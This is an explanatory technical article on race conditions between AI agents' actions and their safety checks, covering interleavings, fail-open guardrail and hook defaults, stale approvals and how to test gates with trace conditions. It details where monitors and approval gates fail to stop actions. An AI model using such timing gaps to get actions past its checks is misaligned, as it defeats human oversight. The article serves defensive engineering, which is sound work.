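# Finding race conditions between AI agents and their safety checks

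## What is a race between an agent's action and its safety check?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending an email, editing a file, or refunding a customer. Some of these actions can't be undone, so developers add a safety check that judges an action and can forbid it. The action and the check often run at the same time, so a forbidden refund may go out only because the check finished a fraction of a second too late. Programmers call this a race condition, a flaw in which whether the outcome is correct depends on the order in which the steps of concurrent tasks happen to run. Each possible order is called an interleaving.

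Race conditions are decades older than language models. Agents are unusually prone to them because a second model or a person often does the safety check, which makes it slow.

### How model output becomes an action

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold (developers also say harness or framework), turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the scaffold's work as a loop in which it sends the model a request, performs the actions the reply calls for, reports the results to the model, and repeats until the task is finished. Joshi, who wrote the catalogue after building a desktop scaffold, treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision".

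OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes how a model requests an action. The scaffold gives the model a list of functions it may request, such as issuing a refund for a lost order. The model responds with a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments. The developer's code runs the function and returns the output to the model, which replies with a final answer or more tool calls. The model never accesses the payment system directly, so a check on the refund has to run in the ordinary code between the tool call and the payment.

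A tool call's effect is the change it makes outside the scaffold, such as a change to the balance on a customer's card. The moment that matters for safety is the commit point. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the stop functions in agent frameworks, places it where the tool can no longer undo the effect by itself, such as when it hands over an email for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. Until then, the scaffold can still discard the work.

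### Where the monitor sits, and why the action does not always wait

A monitor is any component that judges an action, such as a fixed rule, a classifier, a second language model, or a person who clicks "approve". Its decision to allow or deny the action is the verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in commercial use. By default, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users accept 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. It reads the user's messages and the proposed tool call and quickly decides whether to allow or block the action. If it decides to block, it reviews the case again with written reasoning. The action waits for the verdict. But edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, partly because users can review them later and partly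 to avoid delaying routine coding.

The length of the delay depends on the monitor. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds per step for a monitor that explains its verdicts, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work on a step. Llama Guard, a smaller classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds. In *StepGuard* (2026), each check took about 0.6 seconds, and a task needed 4.22 checks on average, which together took 7.24% of the task's total time. The range is wider for agents that control robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured practically no delay per episode for a monitor that matches strings, and 22.81 seconds for one that uses a language model to reason about every low-level movement.

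Waiting a few seconds for a safety check is tolerable on a short task, but *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues against waiting on long ones, where an agent may make dozens or hundreds of tool calls in a row and the delays add up. Its monitor therefore watches a mirrored copy of the agent's events while the agent keeps running, and steps in before the final reply reaches the user. A tool call may have taken effect long before then. Developers who use OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can also choose whether to wait. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises running a check first when starting the agent is too risky or costly, and running it in parallel when speed matters more than wasted work. OpenAI documents elsewhere that checks on user input run in parallel by default. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* also recommends parallel checks to improve response time, but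 warns that checks which alter the input can produce wrong results through race conditions.

Concurrency can also arise when a model makes several tool calls in one reply, which Claude may do by default, according to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*. The interface doesn't specify an order for running the calls, so the developer decides. Anthropic considers independent read-only calls usually safe to run together and suggests that calls with side effects might be better run one after another. If the scaffold runs calls together, one can take effect while the monitor is still checking another.

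When a human must approve an action, the wait grows from seconds to minutes. An approval gate is the scaffold function that should hold the action until somebody records a decision. OpenAI's toolkit can store a paused run and resume it later. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets the agent go on with other tasks while it waits, so one risky operation does not block the whole session. That is sensible engineering, but a person who requires approval for refunds expects no refund to happen until they agree to it and, as Khan observes, is not thinking about scheduling.

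### One thread is enough for a race

Much agent code can run on a single thread with an event loop, a scheduler that switches between tasks only when one waits. Programmers tend to associate races with multiple threads, which can run at the same instant on different processors, but *LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that code written in this asynchronous style also brings in failures related to concurrency. The paper links the style to the slowness of language models. Most functions in the frameworks it tested for bugs have an asynchronous version so that a program can do other work while a model answers.

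The Python documentation's *A Conceptual Overview of asyncio* describes how the event loop in Python's standard library keeps a collection of jobs, runs one until it pauses or finishes, then picks another. According to *Async Python is Secretly Deterministic*, from the software company DBOS, a new task gets its turn only when the current one waits for something that is not ready yet. This means no other task on the loop can interfere between two waits.

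But an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, a database, the payment service or the person. During each wait, the event loop may run any other task that is ready, and that task may change a value the first one has just read. This is why Super Fast Python's tutorial *Asyncio Race Conditions* warns that races are possible even though only one task runs at a time.

The code does not always show clearly where a switch can happen. In Python, waiting for a task hands control back to the loop, but waiting for a bare coroutine (a function call that has not started yet) does not by itself. The Python documentation gives a program in which three such calls run back to back before another task gets a turn. If each call is wrapped in a task, the other task goes first. A small edit that looks like tidying up can therefore introduce a new interleaving.

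The same rule applies to stopping a tool. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop functions of several frameworks and reports that cancelling a run in OpenAI's toolkit reaches an asynchronous tool only at its next wait and does not stop a synchronous tool at all.

### A refund with ten possible orders

Take an agent that handles customer complaints. The model has asked for a refund that the monitor is going to deny, and the scaffold starts two tasks at once. The agent task has three steps:

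- a1: prepare the refund (look up the order, build the payment request);
- a2: read the stop flag, a variable that tells the scaffold to abandon the action;
- a3: commit the refund, unless a2 found the flag set.

The monitor's task has two:

- m1: inspect the tool call;
- m2: record "deny" and set the stop flag.

If a switch between tasks can happen after every step, there are 5!/(3!2!) = 10 possible interleavings. Each task keeps its own steps in order, so choosing which two of the five places in the combined order go to the monitor's steps determines the whole sequence.

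| Interleaving | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| m1 m2 a1 a2 a3 | Blocked |
| m1 a1 m2 a2 a3 | Blocked |
| a1 m1 m2 a2 a3 | Blocked |
| m1 a1 a2 m2 a3 | Goes out: ignored verdict |
| a1 m1 a2 m2 a3 | Goes out: ignored verdict |
| a1 a2 m1 m2 a3 | Goes out: ignored verdict |
| m1 a1 a2 a3 m2 | Goes out: late verdict |
| a1 m1 a2 a3 m2 | Goes out: late verdict |
| a1 a2 m1 a3 m2 | Goes out: late verdict |
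| a1 a2 a3 m1 m2 | Goes out: late verdict |

In the three blocked orders, the flag is set before the agent task reads it, so a3 does nothing. A late verdict is a denial that arrives after the effect has committed, which happens in the four orders where m2 comes after a3. An ignored verdict is a denial recorded before the commit point that still fails to stop the effect. This happens in the three orders where m2 falls between a2 and a3, because the agent task has already read the flag as clear and does not check it again.

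The refund goes out in seven of the ten orderings. These orderings are not equally likely, so the chance of that happening is not simply 70%. If preparing and committing the refund takes 0.3 seconds and the monitor needs 1.5 seconds, the verdict will almost always be late. With a string-matching rule instead, the verdict will almost always arrive in time.

A faster monitor reduces late verdicts, but a denial can still go unseen if it arrives while the code is waiting between a2 and a3. If the code reads the flag and commits without waiting in between, the two steps act as one. The ten possible orders then drop to six. None of the six has an ignored verdict, but three still have a late one. This is hard to arrange for a refund, because committing means reaching a payment service over a network, and the code may have to wait for a connection before it can send the request.

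Joshi observed a case where the monitor was a person and the verdict was ignored. In all three trials, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately brought up the message "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until its side effect had taken place. A failure this consistent may not be a race, because in a race at least one order of events gives the correct result. Khan makes this distinction for some approval gates, where the framework completes the effect in the same step that raises the pause, so no human could react in time.

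### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can also fail by becoming a stale verdict, which means that the arguments or state it covered changed before the effect committed. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), somebody approves the payment of invoice 4711, somebody else then blocks the vendor, and the scaffold is about to pay because it still holds the approval. The monitor's check would have caught the block if the accounts department had entered it before the monitor read the vendor's status. Software review has the same problem. *Loop Engineering* (2026) has a rule that a person's approval of a code change applies to one exact version and lapses when the code changes, even if the review request looks the same. Joshi lists a variant in which the user presses Stop while an approval request is still on screen, and a late click on "Allow" runs the action anyway.

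Security researchers call this pattern time-of-check to time-of-use. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as validating a file or web page and then acting on a stale copy after the original has changed. It names *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the first study devoted to the pattern in language-model agents. In that study, the check can be one of the agent's own tool calls and the use can be a later call, so the gap includes all the time the model spends thinking between them.

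Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals expire in simulators of five self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a service that hands jobs to servers. Using recorded runs, they gave the same deterministic checker each proposed action twice, first with the state at the time of the check and then with the state eight simulator steps later. Between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts differed, depending on the system. Some of those changes were from "deny" to "allow", which is harmless. But of the approvals that were right when given, 3.4% to 24.7% were wrong eight steps later, even though nobody was attacking the systems.

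The rates are a poor guide to refunds or invoices, which change far less often than server load, and the length of a step differs between simulators. Still, in two of the five systems, about 48% of verdicts had already changed after a single step, so a somewhat faster monitor would have made almost no difference there.

### Why ordinary tests miss these orders

The ten orders in the refund example fit in a table, but longer tasks have far more. In general, two tasks with n and m steps have (n+m)!/(n!m!) interleavings. Two tasks of 10 steps each have 184,756, and adding a third task of the same length raises the number to more than 5.5 trillion. Many of these orders have the same outcome. In the refund example, the outcome depends only on where m2 falls relative to a2 and a3. A technique called partial-order reduction uses such facts to skip equivalent orders. An ordinary test runs the program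 in whatever order happens to occur, without searching for others.

Repeated runs usually produce the same order. Suppose a developer tests the refund code with stand-ins for the monitor and the payment service that answer at once, and every step ends in a brief wait. The Python documentation compares the event loop's backlog to a queue of jobs, which the loop works through one at a time, generally in order. If the test starts the monitor first, the two tasks take turns and the order is m1 a1 m2 a2 a3. The scaffold blocks the refund, and the test passes every time. If the test starts the agent task first, the order is a1 m1 a2 m2 a3, which is an ignored verdict, and the test fails every time. The order of two lines in the test file therefore determines whether the developer finds the flaw, and neither version produces a late verdict.

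Stress testing means repeating a test many times, often on a heavily loaded machine, in the hope that the timing will eventually trigger the race. With stand-ins like these, every repetition runs the events in the same order. With real services the timing varies, but it clusters around the usual response times, so an order that requires the monitor to be ten times faster than normal may never occur. The usual workaround is to add a short sleep, but the developer has to know where to put it. A Real Python tutorial demonstrates this in a small threaded program, where the sleep makes the race almost certain to appear. The race is still there without the sleep, but it may not show up.

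Joshi recommends repeating the delicate phases of a stop test thirty times, and reports that one such test failed once in ten grouped runs with no cause found. If a bad order occurs in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, thirty repeats have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If it occurs in one run out of a thousand, the chance is 3%. Unless the test logs every switch, there is also no record of the order that produced a failure, so the developer may be unable to reproduce it.

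## Where do current agent frameworks let an action run before its check is finished?

A developer can find some of the cases where an action runs before its check is finished by reading the framework's documentation, without running a test. The most important rules to look for are whether the action waits for the verdict and what the scaffold does if no verdict comes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish both rules in detail for their agent tools, and both companies' tools have some default settings that let the action go ahead without a verdict.

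### OpenAI's parallel guardrails

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes checks called guardrails. An input guardrail checks the user's message, often with a second model, and raises an error if the message fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes two ways to run one. OpenAI warns that in the default parallel mode, the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools" by the time the guardrail raises an error. If the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, the SDK calls the model only after the guardrail has finished, so a blocked request can't lead to a tool call.

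The parallel design came first, and it surprised some users. In March 2025, rach (2025), in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, proposed changing the Python version so that the agent would wait for its input guardrails to finish. In the proposal's example, an agent that works on a file system could already be deleting files when its guardrail against deletion was triggered. A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run their own check before starting the agent. When rach asked why it was designed this way, the maintainer said it was for latency, because the agent has already made progress if the guardrail passes.

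Users of version 0.1.0 then reported tools running after the guardrail had raised its error. This is an ignored verdict, and the latency argument does not cover it, since finishing a request that the guardrail has already refused saves no time. *Airlock* found that cancelling a run in this toolkit does not stop a synchronous tool, which could explain some of these cases. A later change to the Python version added the option to wait for the guardrail, but parallel running remained the default. RVV-karma, who submitted the documentation for the option, listed preventing race conditions among the reasons to use it.

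Running a guardrail alongside the model's first reply reduces latency, which is a good reason to do it in many applications. The user waits only for the slower of the two instead of for both in turn. *SAFETY SENTRY* reported 1.57 seconds for a monitor and 3.75 seconds for an agent's step. If the guardrail and the reply take those times, the user waits 3.75 seconds instead of 5.32, or 30% less. At these speeds, no tool call can start before the check is finished, because the agent cannot call a tool until the model has replied, and the guardrail finishes two seconds before that.

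A tool can run too early only when the guardrail is slower than the model's first reply. This might happen because the guardrail's service is overloaded or the developer chose a slow, careful model for the guardrail and a fast one for the agent. Tests under normal load will rarely show the problem. Running the guardrail in parallel with the agent saves at most one guardrail's running time per run, because the SDK checks the user's message only once, at the start. That is a large share of the wait for a chatbot that answers in four seconds, but negligible for an agent that works for ten minutes and issues refunds along the way.

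### Which guardrail sees the refund

Even an input guardrail that runs first may miss a bad refund, because it checks the user's message and not the tool call. Input guardrails also run only for the first agent in a chain, so if that agent hands the conversation to a second one, the second agent's input guardrails do not run.

An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer, after the tools have run. If it flags a refund, the agent has already issued that refund. Because this order never varies, the problem is a design limit rather than a race condition.

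OpenAI's tool guardrails are a better fit than a check on the user's message. The developer attaches a guardrail to a particular tool, and the SDK runs it before each call and skips the call if the guardrail rejects it. According to OpenAI, this works for functions the developer has defined, but not for OpenAI's hosted tools or for the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and patch files. A developer who moves a check from the user's message to the tool call therefore has to confirm that the tool supports guardrails.

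When an action needs a person's consent, the SDK pauses the run before the tool starts. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and blocking it if the review times out or becomes unavailable (failing closed), rather than letting it proceed (failing open).

### When the check crashes or runs out of time

A check that crashes never returns a verdict, no matter how long the scaffold waits. Adding a timeout makes the result depend on the check's speed again, because a denial that arrives after the limit doesn't count.

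OpenAI also offers a separate Guardrails library, which puts ready-made checks around calls to a model. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library by default treats a guardrail that fails to execute as one that found nothing wrong, and continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", although the usual term is failing open. A stricter setting raises an exception instead. The guide's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, so under the default a typo in the configuration can switch off a check, and a test that sends only harmless messages would still pass.

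Anthropic's Claude Code lets developers add checks as hooks. A hook can be a script, a request to a web service, a prompt to a model, or a second agent that investigates before it answers. Claude Code runs each hook at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call, and normally waits for the result. A script blocks the call by exiting with code 2.

According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook script that exits with code 1 and prints no valid decision does not block the tool call, even though 1 is the usual Unix code for failure. A script that can't start because its path is mistyped doesn't block the call either. When a script or web request times out, Claude Code cancels it, discards its output and continues. The default limit for hooks that run before a tool call is ten minutes, so few developers will have seen one time out.

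After such a failure, the call goes on to the normal permission checks, where a rule, the user or the auto mode classifier may still stop it. How much protection remains depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook's denial holds even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, so a hook is an obvious place for a last safeguard. But if the hook crashes in that mode, there may be no prompt to stop the call.

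Developers can also build their own agents on Claude Code through Anthropic's Agent SDK, where a hook is a callback, a function inside the developer's program. Anthropic documents a different rule for these. A callback that times out blocks the tool call, while one that crashes lets it continue. The defaults compare as follows:

| Hook | If it crashes | If it times out | Effect of setting `onFailure` to "block" |
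|---|---|---|---|
| Script or web request, before a tool call | Call continues to permission checks | Call continues to permission checks | Failure blocks the call |
| Agent SDK callback, before a tool call | Call continues to permission checks | Call is blocked | Crash blocks the call too |
| Script or web request, before a change of model | Change goes ahead | Change is blocked | Crash blocks the change too |
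| Background script | Cannot block | No time limit by default | None |

Anthropic added the `onFailure` setting for scripts and web requests in version 2.1.295, so a guard on an older version can't use it. The setting also treats invalid output as a failure.

One argument for failing open by default is that developers also use hooks to format code, write logs and send notifications, and a broken formatter should not stop all work. For a hook used as a safety check, the reasoning Anthropic gives for model changes seems more fitting: "A hook that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch." The same reasoning could apply to a refund, but there the developer has to opt in to blocking the action when the hook doesn't answer.

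The default can even depend on what other software is installed. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style scripts, a failed script hook can block the call. If someone later installs Git for Windows and Claude Code detects it, the same failure lets the call run unless the developer has set `onFailure`. A guard that passed its failure test on one laptop may therefore fail it on another.

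### When several checks judge the same action

Claude Code runs all the hooks that match a tool call in parallel. It waits for every hook to finish and then applies the most restrictive answer. From most to least restrictive, the possible answers are deny, defer, ask and allow. ("Defer" pauses the call so that another program can collect a decision.) The order in which the hooks finish therefore doesn't affect the result, and a single denial blocks the call.

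This holds for the verdict but not for everything the hooks do, because a denial from one hook doesn't stop the others from running. Anthropic gives the example of a logging hook that records a command even when another hook denies it. That is useful for a log, but a hook that tells the customer "your refund is on its way" would also run, even if another hook denied the refund.

Hooks can also rewrite a tool's arguments. If two hooks rewrite the same tool's input, Claude Code does not merge the changes or guarantee which version the tool receives, and Anthropic advises against this setup. Even one rewriting hook can make the verdict of a guard running in parallel stale without any outside change, because the guard may have approved arguments that the tool never receives.

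Claude Code has a defence against this in auto mode. If a hook changes the arguments without giving a decision, Claude Code can refuse the call, because the classifier reviewed the model's arguments and not the hook's changes. The model may then request the changed version itself for the classifier to review. If it repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next reply, Claude Code discards any further rewriting and runs the tool with the arguments the classifier reviewed. In some sessions, however, script hooks from settings files can change shell commands and file edits without triggering the refusal.

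The outcome does depend on speed for permission-request hooks, which run when Claude Code is about to ask for permission. If the developer's own program also answers such requests through a callback, the hook and the callback run at the same time and, according to Anthropic, "whichever decides first applies". If the hook needs 1.5 seconds to deny a request and the callback approves it after 0.2 seconds, the approval stands. The denial would stand if the callback took longer than 1.5 seconds. Setting the hook to block on failure doesn't remove the race, since Anthropic notes that this block also counts only if it arrives before the callback answers.

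### Denials that arrive after the scaffold has stopped listening

Developers can run a script hook in the background so that a long job, such as a test suite, does not hold up the agent. Anthropic states that such a hook cannot block an action, because the action will already have completed, so a denial it returns has no effect. Switching a working guard to background mode to save time would therefore stop it from blocking actions. The guard would still produce correct verdicts, and a log of those verdicts would look the same as before.

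A hook can accidentally let an action run before its check is finished if its script starts a second process to make the decision and then exits. Claude Code stops reading the hook's output shortly after the script exits, so it misses a denial that the second process prints later. But if the script prints "allow" and leaves a background process connected to its output, Claude Code refuses the call, because it may not have read the whole answer.

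User interruptions create a similar gap. Before version 2.1.208, a tool call in an Agent SDK program could still proceed if the user interrupted the run while a callback was deciding about it. Claude Code now cancels the call. It also keeps a message from reaching the model if the user presses Escape while hooks are checking it. If a hook blocks the message at the same moment, it stays blocked, so a tester knows the correct outcome for either order of events.

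### Text that appears before the filter has read it

Displayed text also has a commit point, because it can't be taken back once a user has read it. Models usually produce text piece by piece, and applications show it as it arrives. A filter must either hold each piece until it has checked it or check text that the user can already see.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for guardrails on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models. By default, the guardrails hold back each piece of a response until they have scanned it. In asynchronous mode, they send pieces to the user immediately and scan in the background, and AWS warns that inappropriate content may get through before the scan finishes. Microsoft's *content streaming* describes the same two modes for Azure, where the filter's signal in asynchronous mode arrives in steps of up to about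 1,000 characters, so a reader could see a long paragraph before the application receives the signal that it violates the filter. Microsoft first offered the feature only to customers approved to modify their filters, but it is now available to all customers.

Both companies wait for the check to finish by default and offer the faster mode as an option, whereas OpenAI's input guardrails don't wait by default. Readers might expect the stricter default where tools are involved.

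Cisco's gateway for model traffic handles text and tool calls differently. When set to block, it holds the first 1,024 bytes of text by default and scans them before release. After that, it scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. These scans only match patterns, because calling a judge model for every piece would be slow. The gateway holds the pieces of a tool call until the stream has ended, which adds little delay because a scaffold can't run a tool until it has the complete arguments.

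Claude Code has a hook for changing text before display, and Anthropic suggests hiding passwords for online services as one use. Claude Code waits for the hook before displaying the text, but if the hook crashes or exceeds its ten-second limit, Claude Code shows the original text, including any passwords. This fallback is sensible for a hook that only strips formatting.

### How common are these bugs?

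In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied 409 fixed bugs in five open-source frameworks (LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents). They read each bug report and its fix, and sorted the bugs by symptom, cause and location. One of their nine symptoms is "Unexpected Execution Sequence", which earlier studies of such software had not listed. Under another symptom, wrong output, they describe a SmolAgents bug in which a managing agent returned an incomplete answer before it had collected all the results of its parallel work.

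These categories don't give a rate for race conditions, because steps can run in the wrong order with or without a race. If the programmer wrote them in the wrong order, the bug appears every time.

The study's selection criteria probably also make races look rarer than they are. Zhang and colleagues kept only reports that developers had closed as completed and linked to a repair. This excludes complaints that a maintainer rejects because the behaviour is intended, as happened with OpenAI's parallel guardrails, and races that nobody managed to reproduce and repair. Only 273 of the repaired bugs had reproduction code or a configuration detailed enough to analyse what triggered them.

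In the same study, the part of the frameworks that connects to models had the most bugs, 25% of the total, but only 47% of the fixes there came with a test. Without a test, a later edit can bring the bug back unnoticed.

### A benchmark for approvals and checks that go stale

Check-then-use races also appear in public records of security vulnerabilities in agent products. *Mind the Gap* provides a benchmark for studying them under controlled conditions, called TOCTOU-Bench after "time-of-check to time-of-use". Lilienthal and Hong built it from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, an existing test environment in which agents handle banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed tasks that test a different kind of attack and tasks with only one tool call, since a gap between check and use requires at least two. They labelled the remaining 66 by hand and marked 56 as vulnerable, meaning that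 one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed. The label requires only that such a change could cause harm, so it doesn't show that one took place.

They tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request, so that the model plans fewer steps that depend on old information. Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 of the 66.
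- Watching the sequence of tool calls for risky pairs, and halting before the second call. GPT-4o chose the pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. This caught 25% of the vulnerable cases when the monitor saw AgentDojo's reference solutions, and 14% when it saw the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into one tool, so that the model doesn't think in between. In the messaging environment, the average gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

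The first result is a difference of two tasks. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were already so specific that rewriting them left the model few other ways to proceed. The second result is weak because a tool's description doesn't show whether the agent relies on the earlier answer in a particular task. A monitor that misses at least three quarters of the cases cannot be the only safeguard.

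Fusing worked far better by its own measure, shortening the gap by 96%. If outside changes arrive at random, about 96% fewer of them will fall within the gap. But *Mind the Gap* describes the fused calls as atomic, meaning that nothing can come between them, when fusing only keeps out the agent's own reasoning. Another person can still change the calendar during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the calendar service prevents it. The shorter gap also makes the flaw harder to find by repeated testing.

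With all three measures, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which is too small to predict how the combination would do on other tasks.

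## What must a test observe to catch an ignored or late verdict?

Running the refund code in all ten orders can reveal a bug only if the test can tell a good run from a bad one. Testers call the part that decides this the oracle. In *Safety and Liveness Properties*, Wayne uses "behaviour" to mean each possible timeline of a system's events and states, and a system is correct if every behaviour preserves every property the developer wants. Exploring interleavings produces the behaviours, but the developer has to supply the properties and a record of each run detailed enough to check them.

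### Five conditions on a run

Khan turned what people expect of a stop function into four conditions that a program can check on a trace, the ordered record of a run's events. First, no gated effect happens between the pause for approval and the decision. Second, a rejected effect never happens. Third, each logical effect happens at most once, even if the scaffold resumes a paused run and repeats some steps. Fourth, no effect of the run happens after the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout.

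Khan deliberately leaves out whether the information behind a decision is still fresh, so the table adds a fifth condition to cover stale verdicts. The text below uses the short names.

| Name | Condition on the trace |
|---|---|
| Hold | A gated effect commits only after the decision on it |
| Deny | No effect has both a denial and a commit |
| Once | No effect commits twice |
| Stop | No effect of a run commits after the caller has seen that run's cancellation or timeout |
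| Match | An approved effect commits with the same arguments and state version that the approver saw |

Khan's wording of Hold covers every gated effect in the run. Under a literal reading, an approved refund would violate Hold if an email in the same run were still waiting for its own approval. The gate Khan built holds each effect separately, and the table follows that version.

Testing that an effect happens only once depends on what counts as the same effect. If a resumed run gives a repeated refund a new identifier, the trace shows two different effects, and the test can never fail. One of Khan's solutions is to name the effect by its meaning, such as "refund" plus the order number, so that the name stays the same after a restart.

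Match covers both the call's arguments and the state it acts on. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* preserves the arguments by saving the complete call when it asks for approval and resuming from the saved copy. But this doesn't stop someone else from changing the account before the call resumes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which describes a system for enforcing rules about the order of tool calls, assumes that no other process changes the tools' state. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested a case where another payment does change it. The approver allowed a bank transfer only if a reserve stayed in the account, and the other payment then used up the reserve. The agent framework Agno still made the transfer in all four runs of this case with each of three models.

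A strict version check also flags harmless changes, such as a new phone number in the customer's record. The version should therefore cover only the facts the decision depends on, such as whether the shop has already refunded the order.

### Recording the effect where it commits

Existing records of agent runs rarely contain the data needed to check these conditions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for explicit approvals in three public collections. It found none in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, six in the 483 attack sequences of STAC, and two in the 571 records of R-Judge. None of the collections had real timestamps or a structured record of how the state changed.

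This makes even a simple rule useless. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the dominant specification language for verifying such agents. One of the rules is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

which means that, at every point in the run, any destructive action must have an approval somewhere before it. If a trace never contains approvals, the rule flags every destructive action. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields per event, including an approval identifier and the state before and after. They add that better logging would not be enough for AgentDojo, where the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything.

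To detect a race, the log must also show when the effect committed, which can be well after the scaffold called the tool. Khan's test programs write their log entry at the commit point. Suppose the refund code wrote its entry at a1 instead, when the tool starts preparing the payment. The log would contain a refund in all ten orders, including the three where the scaffold blocked it. In the three orders with an ignored verdict, a1 comes before m2, so the log would show a late verdict instead of an ignored one. The developer might then try to speed up the monitor, even though the fault is the gap between reading the flag and committing.

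Waiting for the payment service's reply before writing the entry causes the opposite error. If the denial arrives while the request is on its way, a late verdict looks like an ignored one. If the reply gets lost, the log contains no refund.

In a test, a good place to make the entry is the stand-in for the payment service, which can record each payment request as it arrives. This also catches a refund that reaches the service by another route, such as a shell command, which a log inside the refund tool would miss. Deng and colleagues similarly judged effects from the records of a simulated shop and bank rather than from the agent's final message. On a single thread, the test can add decisions and commits to one shared list, which gives their order without timestamps as long as the code never waits between an event and its entry. Rules such as "an approval expires after 24 hours" do require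 timestamps.

### The ten refund orders under the five conditions

In the refund example, the scaffold should hold the refund from the moment the model requests it, and m2 is the decision. The conditions then give these results:

| Orders | Hold | Deny | Once, Stop and Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with the refund blocked | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Three with an ignored verdict | Pass | Fail | Pass |
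| Four with a late verdict | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Deny fails in all seven orders where the refund goes out, and Hold shows whether the verdict was late or ignored. The exact wording of Deny matters because the four late orders would pass a condition that forbids a denied effect only after the decision, such as the refusal safety property that Deng and colleagues use. In those four orders, the refund went out before the decision.

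The passes in the last column mean little because the example has no resumed run, cancellation or approval that could break those three conditions. Testing them requires other scenarios, such as a restart just after the refund commits, a user who presses Stop, or an amount that changes after approval.

Stop only counts effects that occur after the caller sees the timeout. One framework in Khan's study passed because it reported the timeout only after the work had finished and its effect had occurred. A developer who needs the deadline itself to hold should log the deadline as a separate event.

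### Why an exception is not enough

An obvious way to test a safety check is to request a forbidden refund and expect an error. In Python, the test might look like this:

```python
with pytest.raises(ActionDenied):
    await handle_complaint(forbidden_refund)
```

The test passes if the scaffold raises `ActionDenied`. The monitor denies the refund in all ten orders, so if the scaffold raises that error on every denial, the test passes in all ten, even though the customer has the money in seven of them. OpenAI's users reported the same combination, with tools running after a guardrail had raised its error. Khan's tests therefore check both the error the caller sees and the number of effects.

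The missing lines check the payment log:

```python
await all_tasks_finished()
assert payments.commits("refund:order-17") == []
```

The first of these lines matters as much as the second. If the scaffold raises the error as soon as m2 runs and the test reads the log immediately, the test catches the four late verdicts but misses the three ignored ones, because the agent task has not sent those refunds yet. Python's `asyncio.run` cancels unfinished tasks when the main one ends, so the refunds may never go out during the test, though they would on a server that keeps running.

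Checking that an approval step exists is no better. Deng and colleagues ran each of 59 public workflows for the automation tool n8n twice, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". All had an approval step, but four carried out the action after "Reject". Three of those never used the answer. The fourth correctly followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved".

### A scaffold that blocks everything passes

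*Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing*, by the makers of the financial transactions database TigerBeetle, distinguishes safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). All five conditions in the table are safety properties, so a scaffold that never runs a tool passes all of them in every interleaving.

Deng and colleagues included such a scaffold as a baseline. It prevented all 100 denied effects and completed none of the 100 approved ones. A baseline that carried out every action had the opposite result. Real systems can also fail to carry out approved actions, though less extremely. After certain pauses, the framework CrewAI recorded the approval but never returned to the approved step, which left 336 of 672 approved actions undone. It also blocked all 672 rejected actions, so a test of safety alone would have given it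 a perfect score.

The matching liveness property for an approval gate is that every held action eventually gets a decision. Khan leaves this out of the four conditions because it depends on the approver, but suggests ensuring it with a watchdog, a small program that rejects a held action when its deadline passes. A scaffold that instantly denies everything also meets this requirement, so a test should also require approved actions to happen. Deng and colleagues require this within a fixed number of steps, provided the action is still possible and the approval is still valid.

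The limit exists because a test can detect a safety violation as soon as it happens, but can't conclude that an action will never happen just because it hasn't happened yet. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a tool that checks agents' traces against such rules. It can block a call that breaks a rule about order, but it checks rules containing "eventually" only after the run has ended.

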